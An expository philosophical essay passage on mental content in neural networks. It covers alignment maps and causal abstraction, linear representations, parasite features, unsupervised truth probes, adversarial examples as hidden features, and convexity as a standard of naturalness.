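Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 1, and the network's output is their weighted sum, with weights of 2 and −1. The output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If we replace the first activation with the sum of the two, the activations become 4 and 1. If we also change the weights to 2 and −3, the output is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1, which is still 5. The output stays the same for any original activations *a* and *b*, because 2(*a* + *b*) − 3*b* = 2*a* − *b*.

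We could build the second version by changing the weights that feed the first unit, and no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Even if we leave the original network unchanged, someone who knows every weight can describe it as storing *a* and *b*, or as storing *a* + *b* and *b*. If *a* measures how dog-shaped something is and *b* measures how furry it is, then under the second description the network stores a mixture of shape and fur and later corrects for the fur.

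Experiments on the units can't settle which description is right. If we raise *b* by 1 and hold *a* fixed, the output falls by 1. If we raise *b* by 1 and hold *a* + *b* fixed, the output falls by 3, because *a* has to fall by 1 as well. Both descriptions give the same result for every physical change to the network, and they differ only in which change counts as changing *b* alone.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Let *h* be the list of activations, *w* the list of weights that read them, and *A* any invertible matrix, which is a reversible way of replacing each number with a weighted sum of all of them. Replacing *h* with *Ah* and *w* with *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (the transposed inverse of *A*, applied to *w*) leaves the output the same but can change the angles between directions. In the example, the angle between the directions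 for *a* and *b* changes from 90 to 45 degrees. Yao and colleagues conclude that if a quantity differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of the function.

Changes of variable don't have to involve weighted sums. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four yes-or-no inputs. On one description, it works out whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then checks whether those two results agree. On another, it works out whether the first two match and, separately, the final answer, which it copies to the output. Each pair of intermediate values determines the other, so switching between the descriptions loses no information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that such translations combine with other exact mappings. An algorithm that describes a network in one set of variables therefore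 also describes the network re-expressed in another.

### Where the architecture limits the freedom

A real network can be re-expressed only in certain ways if the result has to run on the same architecture. Many layers apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. If *a* is 3 and *b* is −1, applying ReLU first and then adding gives 3, but adding first gives 2. We therefore can't generally mix two units before a ReLU without changing what the network computes. We can still double a unit's input and halve the weights applied to its output, because the two changes cancel. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that even this rescaling changes the result with GELU, a smoother function that many language models use instead.

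Other parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, allow more freedom. Its attention layers multiply "queries" by "keys", and Yao and colleagues note that in the standard version a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. The layers also share a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *ARO* (2026) shows that in transformers with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, we can rotate this whole list and adjust all the matrices that touch it so that the function stays the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds much less freedom if we keep the normalisation layers' scaling factors in place. If those factors differ enough to distinguish the coordinates, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

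These limits give us some reason to take individual coordinates seriously. But they concern which other networks of the same type would compute the same function, and we can still describe the network we have in different variables. According to Yao and colleagues, a claim about a model has to hold under at least the changes that the architecture allows, and researchers may have reasons to demand more.

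### Matching a network to an algorithm

Perhaps we can find the right variables by looking for a sensible algorithm in the network. This is the idea behind causal abstraction. Under this approach, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's corresponding variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good language model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as they do here, or ABAB. The algorithm answers with the first name if the order is ABBA and the second if it is ABAB.

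We can test whether a network implements the algorithm as follows:

1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the order is ABAB.
2. Use an alignment map, which is a reversible function, to translate a layer's activations into new variables, some of which are supposed to stand for the order of the names.
3. Replace those variables in the first run with their values from the second.
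4. Translate back into activations and let the network finish.

If the network now outputs "Kristi", its output matches the algorithm's. The proportion of interventions that produce such a match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, usually allowing only linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, given fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then be used to identify the input from the activations and replace them with activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The other assumptions are that the possible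 inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. The team used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned to give the right name. With non-linear alignment maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were random, with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, on a small network that checks whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy with random weights.

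The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In the trained version of the small network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network stores the variables in the earlier layers. But non-linear maps did almost perfectly in all three layers.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a matching map from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences, accuracy was low. In the small network, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which copies the first input and works out the rest in one step. They think their maps were too weak for that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to explore which maps to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction, and the low accuracy on new names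 supports them.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

A network may have many explanations even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

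They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, and on average each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. To see how one unit can have two interpretations, suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. If we count activations above 0.3 as "true", the unit computes "or". If we count only activations above 0.7 as "true", it computes "and". Both interpretations are valid if we can interpret the later units to match.

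They then did the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer grew from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Networks that do many things may therefore have fewer explanations for each, but real networks are also much larger than these. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

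Some of these circuits may differ only in units that hardly matter, so the totals probably overstate the disagreement. But some of the disagreement is real, because "and" and "or" are different functions and the two candidate algorithms also differ. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would leave only one. They also ask whether we need only one, since several could be good enough for predicting and controlling a network.

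Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has a single true explanation, contained in its own mechanisms. They distinguish explanations that only match the network's outputs from those whose steps also match its activations, layer by layer. This standard is sensible but hard to apply without already knowing the vehicles. We need an alignment map to compare the value of an algorithm's step, such as "ABBA", with the hundreds of numbers in a layer's activations. We therefore still have to decide which maps to allow.

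### Is this the permutation argument again?

The two-number example works the same way as the permutation argument. In both, two changes cancel and the result stays the same. The new weights undo the mixing of the activations, just as the twisted predicate undoes the reshuffling of the names' referents.

But the permutation argument changes what a fixed set of words is about, whereas re-expressing a network changes what counts as a word. Deciding what the network's vehicles are would therefore not determine their contents. Even if everyone agreed that *a* is a vehicle, someone could still interpret it as being about each picture's partner instead of the picture itself.

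The rival descriptions of a network can also both be true, like distances in miles and in kilometres, whereas "Billy" can't refer both to Billy and only to the Taj Mahal. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. The choice of variables still matters to someone who wants to remove a concept from a network. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, setting *a* to zero and leaving *b* alone changes the output from 5 to −1, but setting *a* + *b* to zero and leaving *b* alone changes it to −3.

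The theorem about alignment maps is closer to Williams's use of Henkin's construction. It builds a match from scratch instead of altering a correct interpretation, which helps explain how untrained networks can appear to implement an algorithm. Unlike a model built from numbers, a learned alignment map yields predictions about new cases that can be wrong. Experiments can therefore expose many bad alignment maps, but not a permuted interpretation, because it fits every possible case as well as the ordinary interpretation does.

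### Linear maps as an eligibility constraint

Requiring alignment maps to be linear restricts vehicles in much the same way as Lewis's eligibility constraint restricts contents. It allows a direction or a flat subspace but excludes a scattered set of activations because of its form, even if that set fits the data perfectly. But Lewis weighed eligibility against fit, whereas linearity is usually a strict requirement. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any concept that a network stores non-linearly, however good the evidence for it.

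Crazy Cate could ask why straight lines should have anything to do with representation. We can give her a better answer than Sensible Sandy had. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a linearly encoded property directly, without first decoding it. This reason to prefer linear vehicles comes from the network, not from the interpreter's language. It isn't decisive, since later layers also apply non-linear functions and could decode more complicated vehicles.

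Some evidence also comes from Sutter and colleagues, who followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the task with the names at around step 3,000. A complex non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy throughout, even before training began. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. The team found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument, and the linear maps sometimes did better than the model.

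Theoretical support comes from work on identifiability, the study of when a learner must recover the factors that produced its data. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) is that **z** = **Ac**, where **c** lists the values of the concepts behind an input, **z** lists the activations and **A** is a fixed matrix. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) argues that ordinary training for classification can lead to representations like this. Such results rely on assumptions about how the data arise and apply to a network that has reached the best possible training score, which real networks may not reach.

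Much of the literature provides less support than its size suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of earlier work assumes the hypothesis in order to justify linear tools, so the success of the hypothesis there can't count as an independent test of it. Yao and colleagues add that the hypothesis is a family of claims. In some versions a concept is a displacement added to the activations, and in others it is a set of weights for reading a property off them. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when we re-express the network, as the activations and weights did in the two-number example.

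Linearity excludes the most contrived candidates, but it doesn't determine which directions are the vehicles. In the example above, replacing *a* with *a* + *b* is a linear change, so a rule that allows all linear maps allows both descriptions.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper on the non-linear dilemma, finds that linear maps can also be misleading. It imagines a language model with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a separate unit that records the gender of the sentence's subject but influences nothing. A linear map can still make it look as though gender controls the verb.

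An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let *g* be −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and let *s* be −1 for both. The network produces a singular verb when *s* is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. The alignment map replaces *g* and *s* with their sum, *g* + *s*, and their difference, *s* − *g*. These are −3 and 1 for "the man", and 1 and −3 for "the woman". If we run the network on "the man" but swap in the sum from "the woman", the sum and the difference are both 1. Converting back gives a *g* of 0 and an *s* of 1, so the verb becomes plural. The experiment appears to show that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the map created that connection by mixing *g* and *s*.

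*Parasite Features* reports the same effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The mistake is easy to spot there, because nobody would believe that this model makes verbs plural after "the woman". A second case is more worrying because a widely used benchmark had suggested that a model might add two-digit numbers by using a "carry the one" variable, as children learn to do. The paper reports a linear map for this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping in the variable's value from a sum without a carry tended to change the model's answer as the algorithm predicts, for example from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64.

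They then deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map. If the model needed those dimensions for carrying, it should have got many sums wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds in some other way.

The team also compared these cases with a genuine one, in which a singular or plural subject controls the verb. The direction that separates the inputs could line up with the direction that changes the output in the genuine case, but the two were at right angles in the parasitic cases. A right angle is a useful warning sign, but angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so the test relies on suitable coordinates. The deletion test doesn't depend on angles in the same way, and it comes closer to measuring what we want to know, which is whether the network uses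 the state.

### A consistency test that any feature can pass

Suppose we consider only linear vehicles and look for one with a particular content, such as what a language model takes to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to do this without labels for which statements are true. The idea was that truth, unlike most other features, is consistent in that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

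The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations and gives each text a probability, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training minimises

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both.

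Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score. For example, a probe could set *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 when a question contains the letter "z", and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms would always be zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it.

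Experiments showed that training a probe can find the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that contained film reviews. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones until the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy then fell to chance, and many probes instead detected which word had been added, some with 100% accuracy. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's.

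Describing the probes as tracking Alice's opinion already assumes an answer to the content question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text. Both interpretations fit the experiment equally well.

### Should a belief look the same everywhere?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, and coherence is only one of them. The others are that the state is accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, that the model uses it in deciding what to output, and that it is uniform across subjects.

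Accuracy is a version of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for true beliefs instead of the reasonable ones that Lewis and Williams prefer, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet. But accuracy has the same problem as green and grue. In any usable set of test sentences, the true ones may also be the ones that are easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe. In earlier work, they tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on simple factual sentences. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

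Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants, so that we can read all these beliefs with the same method. The representation would not be uniform if one direction meant "true" for cities and the opposite direction meant "true" for numbers. Uniformity works as another eligibility constraint because it counts against vehicles that we can only specify case by case.

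Requiring uniformity is less effective against gerrymandered contents. A model could uniformly represent what most people believe, and we would have to test it on popular misconceptions to discover that it wasn't representing truth. Some evidence also suggests that real models are not very uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

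Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, because we need it to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answers. What counts as uniform will change as our methods improve, so the standard depends partly on the interpreter, as it does in the proposal to measure eligibility in English. They accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state that represented them.

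## What could count as natural for a neural network?

After researchers establish that a classifier uses the direction that is active on pictures of dogs, they still have to decide what the direction represents, and counting correct answers isn't enough to decide this. To prefer *dog* to *dog-like texture*, or to *dog if photographed before 2030, otherwise cat*, they need a ranking of properties. Lewis and Williams developed their rankings with people in mind, but a network may detect properties that people have never noticed.

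### A pattern that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. A photograph of a cat may look the same to us after the alteration, while a classifier confidently calls it a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations add patterns that are in fact associated with dogs in the data, although people can't see them. Many researchers had regarded such errors as aberrations.

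They define a feature as any function *f* that gives each picture a number. Let *y* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f* is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. In an invented example, ear shape has an average of 0.8, which an attacker can lower only to 0.7. A fine pattern in the pixels has an average of 0.6, which an attacker can lower to −0.4, so that it points to the wrong animal. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it favours using both.

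Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. They took a training picture, such as one of a cat, and chose another class, such as dog.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a dog.
3. They labelled it "dog", although anyone looking at it would still see a cat.
4. They trained a new network only on pictures like this, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

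CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new network scored 63.3% when the false labels were random, and 43.7% when all the pictures of one kind of thing, such as cats, had the same false label. The second result is more surprising, because a network that had learned what cats look like from those pictures would mislabel every ordinary cat.

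Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". The content of the dog direction could therefore be the *hidden pattern* that accompanies dogs in the training pictures, instead of *dog*. When an altered picture of a cat activates the direction, the network is mistaken if the content is *dog*, but not if it is the hidden pattern. An interpreter who wants the network to be right as often as possible should therefore choose the hidden pattern, much as they would take "gold" to cover pyrite seen in poor light.

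### Six standards

Lewis's standard was closeness to fundamental physics. If dogs have a finite physical definition, this standard ranks *dog* above the dated content, whose obvious definition contains those of dog and cat. How it ranks texture is unclear, and it may rank the hidden pattern above *dog*. The pattern depends on brightness in a grid of pixels, and a classifier's weights (about 25 million in the commonly used ResNet-50) could give it a long but finite definition, whereas dogs may have no finite definition.

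We could instead call something natural only if it plays a role in the explanations of some science. Dogs play one in biology, dog-like texture may play one in the study of vision, and the dated content plays none. But the result depends on which sciences we include. Ilyas and colleagues use hidden patterns to explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools another, so if we include machine learning, the hidden pattern qualifies too.

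A property is projectable for a learner if the cases the learner has met give it reason to expect the same of new ones. This depends on the learner's environment. A child who hears one dog bark can expect other dogs to bark, but an image classifier encounters only pictures and labels. For the classifier, dogs, dog-like texture and the hidden pattern can all be good guides from the training pictures to the test pictures. The dated content can also be a good guide until 2030, and we can exclude it only if Goodman's puzzle has a solution.

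Another standard is based on how similar pictures are in the network's activation space. A content is more natural by this standard if the pictures it applies to occupy a compact or convex region, roughly one without gaps or dents. Pictures of dogs from 2031 will presumably fall among pictures of dogs from 2027, so the region for the dated content would have many gaps. But if we include altered pictures, the hidden pattern counts as more natural than *dog*, because the altered cats fall among the dogs.

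Researchers who label directions with ordinary words usually assume that a network's concepts match human categories. This standard favours *dog* over the hidden pattern, but there are several kinds of human category. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, distinguishes concepts that depend on physical reality, on social convention and on personal experience. Biologists classify bats and whales together as mammals, although they look very different, while everyday words often have vaguer meanings, and people use them without deferring to experts. A network could match a biologist's concept of a dog without matching a small child's. Judging naturalness by human categories counts against concepts that people lack, as does measuring eligibility in English.

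The last standard is whether many different learners use a concept. It favours *dog* if people and many kinds of network use that concept, but the result depends on how different the learners have to be.

The table shows which content each standard favours when we compare *dog* with each of its rivals.

| Standard | Dog or dog-like texture? | Dog or dog before 2030, otherwise cat? | Dog or the hidden pattern? |
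|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to physics | Unclear | Dog, if it has a finite definition | Possibly the pattern |
| Role in a science | Probably dog | Dog | Dog, unless machine learning counts |
| Projectability for the learner | Depends on the pictures it meets | Dog, if Goodman's puzzle has a solution | Either, unless someone alters the pictures |
| Compact or convex region | Depends on where shorn dogs and furry rugs fall | Dog | The pattern, if we include altered pictures |
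| Human categories | Probably dog | Dog | Dog |
| Use by many learners | Depends on the learners | Dog | Depends on the learners |

On plausible assumptions, all six standards count against the dated content, but they differ on texture and the hidden pattern, which are the kinds of rival that researchers encounter in practice.

### Artefacts or real features?

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connected these hidden patterns with Goodman's puzzle. If networks make good predictions from features that people can't perceive, scientists may have to rely on properties that seem as strange to us as grue. But a feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact. For example, we can use lens flare in a photograph to work out where the sun was, even though the camera's lens produces the flare. Buckner argued that machine learning needs a theory of artefacts to distinguish real features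 that only networks can detect from artefacts of how networks process data.

Later experiments help to make this distinction. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with false labels and got scores of 62.0% and 33.4%, so the main result holds up. But they also found many alterations that work differently, which they call "adversarial bugs". To identify these, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. On this measure, 1 means that the average outputs for the original and altered pictures differ as much as those for two ordinary pictures from different classes. A value near 0 means that the alteration exploits a blind spot in one particular network.

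Small alterations were often bugs. When the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1 step on a scale of 255, 64.3% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% with a limit of 3 steps and 0.2% with a limit of 8.

Other networks also learned almost nothing from bugs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with alterations designed not to affect the copies, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes usually removed the effect of these alterations. After these changes, the attacked network again gave the original class for 85.7% of the pictures, whereas with ordinary adversarial examples it still gave the attacker's chosen class 95.1% of the time.

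Bugs are therefore artefacts of individual networks. It is less clear whether the shared patterns are artefacts, because the copies had the same architecture, training data and training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and trained networks on it with three other methods, none of which uses labels. One trains the network to treat two versions of the same picture as similar, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove noise.

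They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures. The lowest ratio for any method was 0.31 with non-robust features and 0.79 with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

This may underestimate how common hidden patterns are. The features came from a classifier trained with labels, so the other methods may rely on hidden patterns of their own that this dataset leaves out. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one learning method rarely work on another, as we would expect if each method has its own patterns.

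The answer to Buckner's question therefore seems to be that both kinds exist. Some alterations exploit a fault in a single network. Others use patterns that really are in the photographs, since the same patterns help to classify unaltered ones. But these patterns seem to be useful mainly to networks that learn in a particular way, so they are much less like natural kinds than gold is.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on hidden patterns, no explanation can both make sense to people and be faithful to the network. Labeling the direction "dog", for example, leaves out part of what activates it. Adversarial training can reduce the problem. The network learns from pictures that an attacker keeps altering, which makes fragile patterns less useful. Crawford and colleagues found that an attacker had to change pixels by about 13 steps to manipulate the shared features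 of such a network, compared with about 3 for an ordinary one. So which pictures a network treats as similar depends partly on the people who train it.

### Natural in the world or natural to a mind

Two of the standards, closeness to physics and a role in science, are about how the world is, while convexity and a match with human categories are about how a mind organises what it meets. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, call the first kind ontological naturalness and the second cognitive naturalness. Lewis wanted the ontological kind and rejected what he called a "psychologistic" theory, which would make some properties more natural just because people happen to think about them.

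Cognitive naturalness is also different from Weatherson's epistemic naturalness, which is about what a mind has reason to expect. A superstitious person may find it easy to group everything they believe brings bad luck, but they have no good reason to generalise about the group.

The psychologist and philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed the most detailed theory of cognitive naturalness. He represents concepts as regions in a "conceptual space", in which similar things are close together. To construct such a space, researchers typically ask people how similar various items are, such as colour patches, and have a computer arrange the items so that the distances between them match the answers as closely as possible (Scholz 2025, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*). For colour, the result has three dimensions, which we can interpret as hue, saturation and brightness.

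Gärdenfors's criterion is that natural concepts correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points is also in the region. Green satisfies this, because any colour between two shades of green is also green. Grue does not, if we add a dimension for the time when someone first examines a thing. A green thing examined one year before *t* is grue, and so is a blue thing examined three years after *t*. A blue-green thing examined one year after *t* is halfway between them, but it is not blue and therefore not grue.

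One way to get convex regions is to choose a prototype, or typical example, for each concept and assign each thing to the nearest prototype. Gärdenfors regards convexity as necessary but not sufficient for naturalness. In later work with Igor Douven, he adds principles of economy, such as that concepts should be informative and easy to process.

The criterion depends on the choice of space, and Gärdenfors noted in 1990 that a suitable choice might make any property count as natural. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could propose a space in which grue is convex and green isn't. Gärdenfors can answer that researchers construct the space from judgments people actually make. We don't have to invent a space for a network either, because we can measure its activations, but we still have to choose a layer and a measure of distance.

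Scholz and Vosgerau object that the convexity criterion doesn't connect concepts with the world. Orcs and wizards are easy to think about and probably have convex regions, but they are not natural kinds. Scholz and Vosgerau distinguish the problem of abundance, that there are too many properties, from the problem of objectivity, finding the properties that mark real divisions. They think convexity helps only with abundance, and suggest the name "cognitive sparseness" instead of "cognitive naturalness".

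This objection is less serious for a theory of content than for a theory of natural kinds, because people do think about orcs and an interpreter must be able to say so. A more serious problem for our purposes is that Gärdenfors takes words to refer to regions in conceptual space, not directly to things in the world. Applied to a network, this would make the region of activations both the vehicle and the content, and we would still not know whether the direction represents dogs or dog-like texture.

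### Convex regions in trained networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues measured convexity in networks that process photographs, speech, text, movement data and images of blood cells (*On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). The project's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, calls convexity "surprisingly common in deep networks" in Jensen's *Peeking inside AI brains* (2025), an article from the researchers' university.

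They used two measures. The Euclidean one takes two inputs that the network puts in the same class and draws a straight line between their activations in a layer. It then runs the rest of the network from each of ten evenly spaced points on the line. If eight of the points produce that class, the pair scores 0.8.

But the realistic activations in a layer may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two of them would leave that surface. The other measure therefore connects each input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path through these connections from one member of the class to another. The score is the proportion of inputs along the path that are in the class.

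Both kinds of convexity were common in all five areas. The graph scores were significantly higher than random labels would give, which is about 1 divided by the number of classes. The scores generally increased after fine-tuning, which means training a network further for a particular task.

Some of this convexity is inevitable. The last layer computes a weighted sum for each class, and the class with the highest sum is the network's prediction. If the sum for "dog" is higher than the sum for "cat" by 2 at one point and by 4 at another, it is higher by 3 halfway between them. Every class is therefore convex in the last layer under the Euclidean measure, whatever the network has learned, so the scores from earlier layers are more informative.

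Tětková and colleagues also tested Gärdenfors's idea that convex concepts are easier to learn. After fine-tuning, the network tended to recognise a class better if that class had been more convex beforehand. The correlations were 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the Euclidean one. The paper calls this association strong, but convexity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in recognition between classes. This is some evidence that convexity matters for learning, but a weak basis for choosing between two contents.

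Euclidean convexity has an advantage over angles between directions because it stays the same under any invertible linear change of variables, such as replacing *a* with *a* + *b* in the earlier example of one network with two descriptions. The graph measure is less stable, because stretching some distances more than others can change which inputs are neighbours.

However, these measurements describe the region of inputs that a network classifies as dogs, and that region is the same whichever content we assign to the network's concept. To compare contents, we would have to test whether pictures that actually show dogs form a more convex region than pictures with dog-like texture. We would need pictures of shorn dogs and furry rugs as well as ordinary pictures, so that the two sets differ.

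In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity correlates with how well image models agree with human behaviour. So convexity and agreement with people, two of the six standards, may often favour the same contents. Even if they do, we would still need a reason to think that agreement with people determines a network's concepts.

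### Do theories of content assume a human thinker?

We could look for the content in the network's history instead of ranking the candidates. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this approach in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a network, SmartCredit, that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's 150,000 or so connections, but these don't explain this, because the same program could have predicted people's political views or favourite films if it had been trained on different data.

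Cappelen and Dever conclude that the content of an AI system depends on things outside it, including its causal history. Philosophers have proposed many such theories for human language, but Cappelen and Dever think these are too closely tied to human beings. In Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, someone first gives a thing a name, and later speakers intend to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. SmartCredit has no such intentions, no human childhood and no human way of learning language.

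They therefore recommend abstraction, which means working out what such a theory requires in general, removing the parts that are specific to people, and looking for what could play the same role in a machine. Kripke's theory requires an event that connects a term to something in the world and a way of preserving the connection. For SmartCredit, the connection could come from the millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and training could preserve it.

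There may be several ways to make a theory more abstract, so we also need a principle for choosing among them. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the one that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. This is reasonable if we want to learn from AI systems, but it makes the theory human-centred again, because what a network represents would depend partly on what is informative to us.

This approach favours *dog* for the image classifier. The people who labelled the training pictures were responding to dogs and not to hidden patterns, so an altered picture of a cat makes the classifier represent something false. But nobody labelled the internal direction, and a history that gives content to the network's final answer doesn't automatically give content to each step before it. Lucie has a similar problem when she points to one of SmartCredit's units and asks what its output, 13,483, means.

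The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a harder case. Their new networks learned the label "dog" from pictures in which people see other things, but often applied it correctly to ordinary dogs. If the training pictures alone determine the content, it is hard to see how the label could mean *dog*. Cappelen and Dever could trace the history further back, since the pictures were altered using a classifier trained on real pictures of dogs. But then they would need a rule for how far back to go.

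In his 2025 paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers argues that we should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes as well as the concepts active in it. Examples of such attitudes are believing that there is a dog in the picture and wanting there to be one. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in an AI system.

This matters for the choice of content because an active concept is neither true nor reasonable by itself. In a language model, a dog direction might be active when the model represents that there is a dog, that there is no dog, or that someone wants a dog. We can use charity to choose between contents only if we know which of these attitudes the concept belongs to. For a simple image classifier, the obvious candidate is the judgment that the picture shows a dog, though it is debatable whether such a simple system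 makes judgments.

### What is a network's evidence?

Williams derived a version of eligibility from the notion of good reasons, using the example of someone who examines 500 emeralds and generalises. To apply the argument to a network, we need to know what its evidence is and which of its operations count as induction.

Training resembles induction with the training set as evidence, since the network learns from labelled pictures and can then classify new ones. It differs from Williams's case because the thinker there already has a concept and uses it to generalise, whereas training produces the dog direction. It also isn't clear who is doing the reasoning, since the training procedure changes the network from outside.

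Alternatively, the evidence could be the picture the network is currently classifying. But labelling a single picture is recognition rather than induction, just as a person who sees that something is green hasn't yet generalised about anything.

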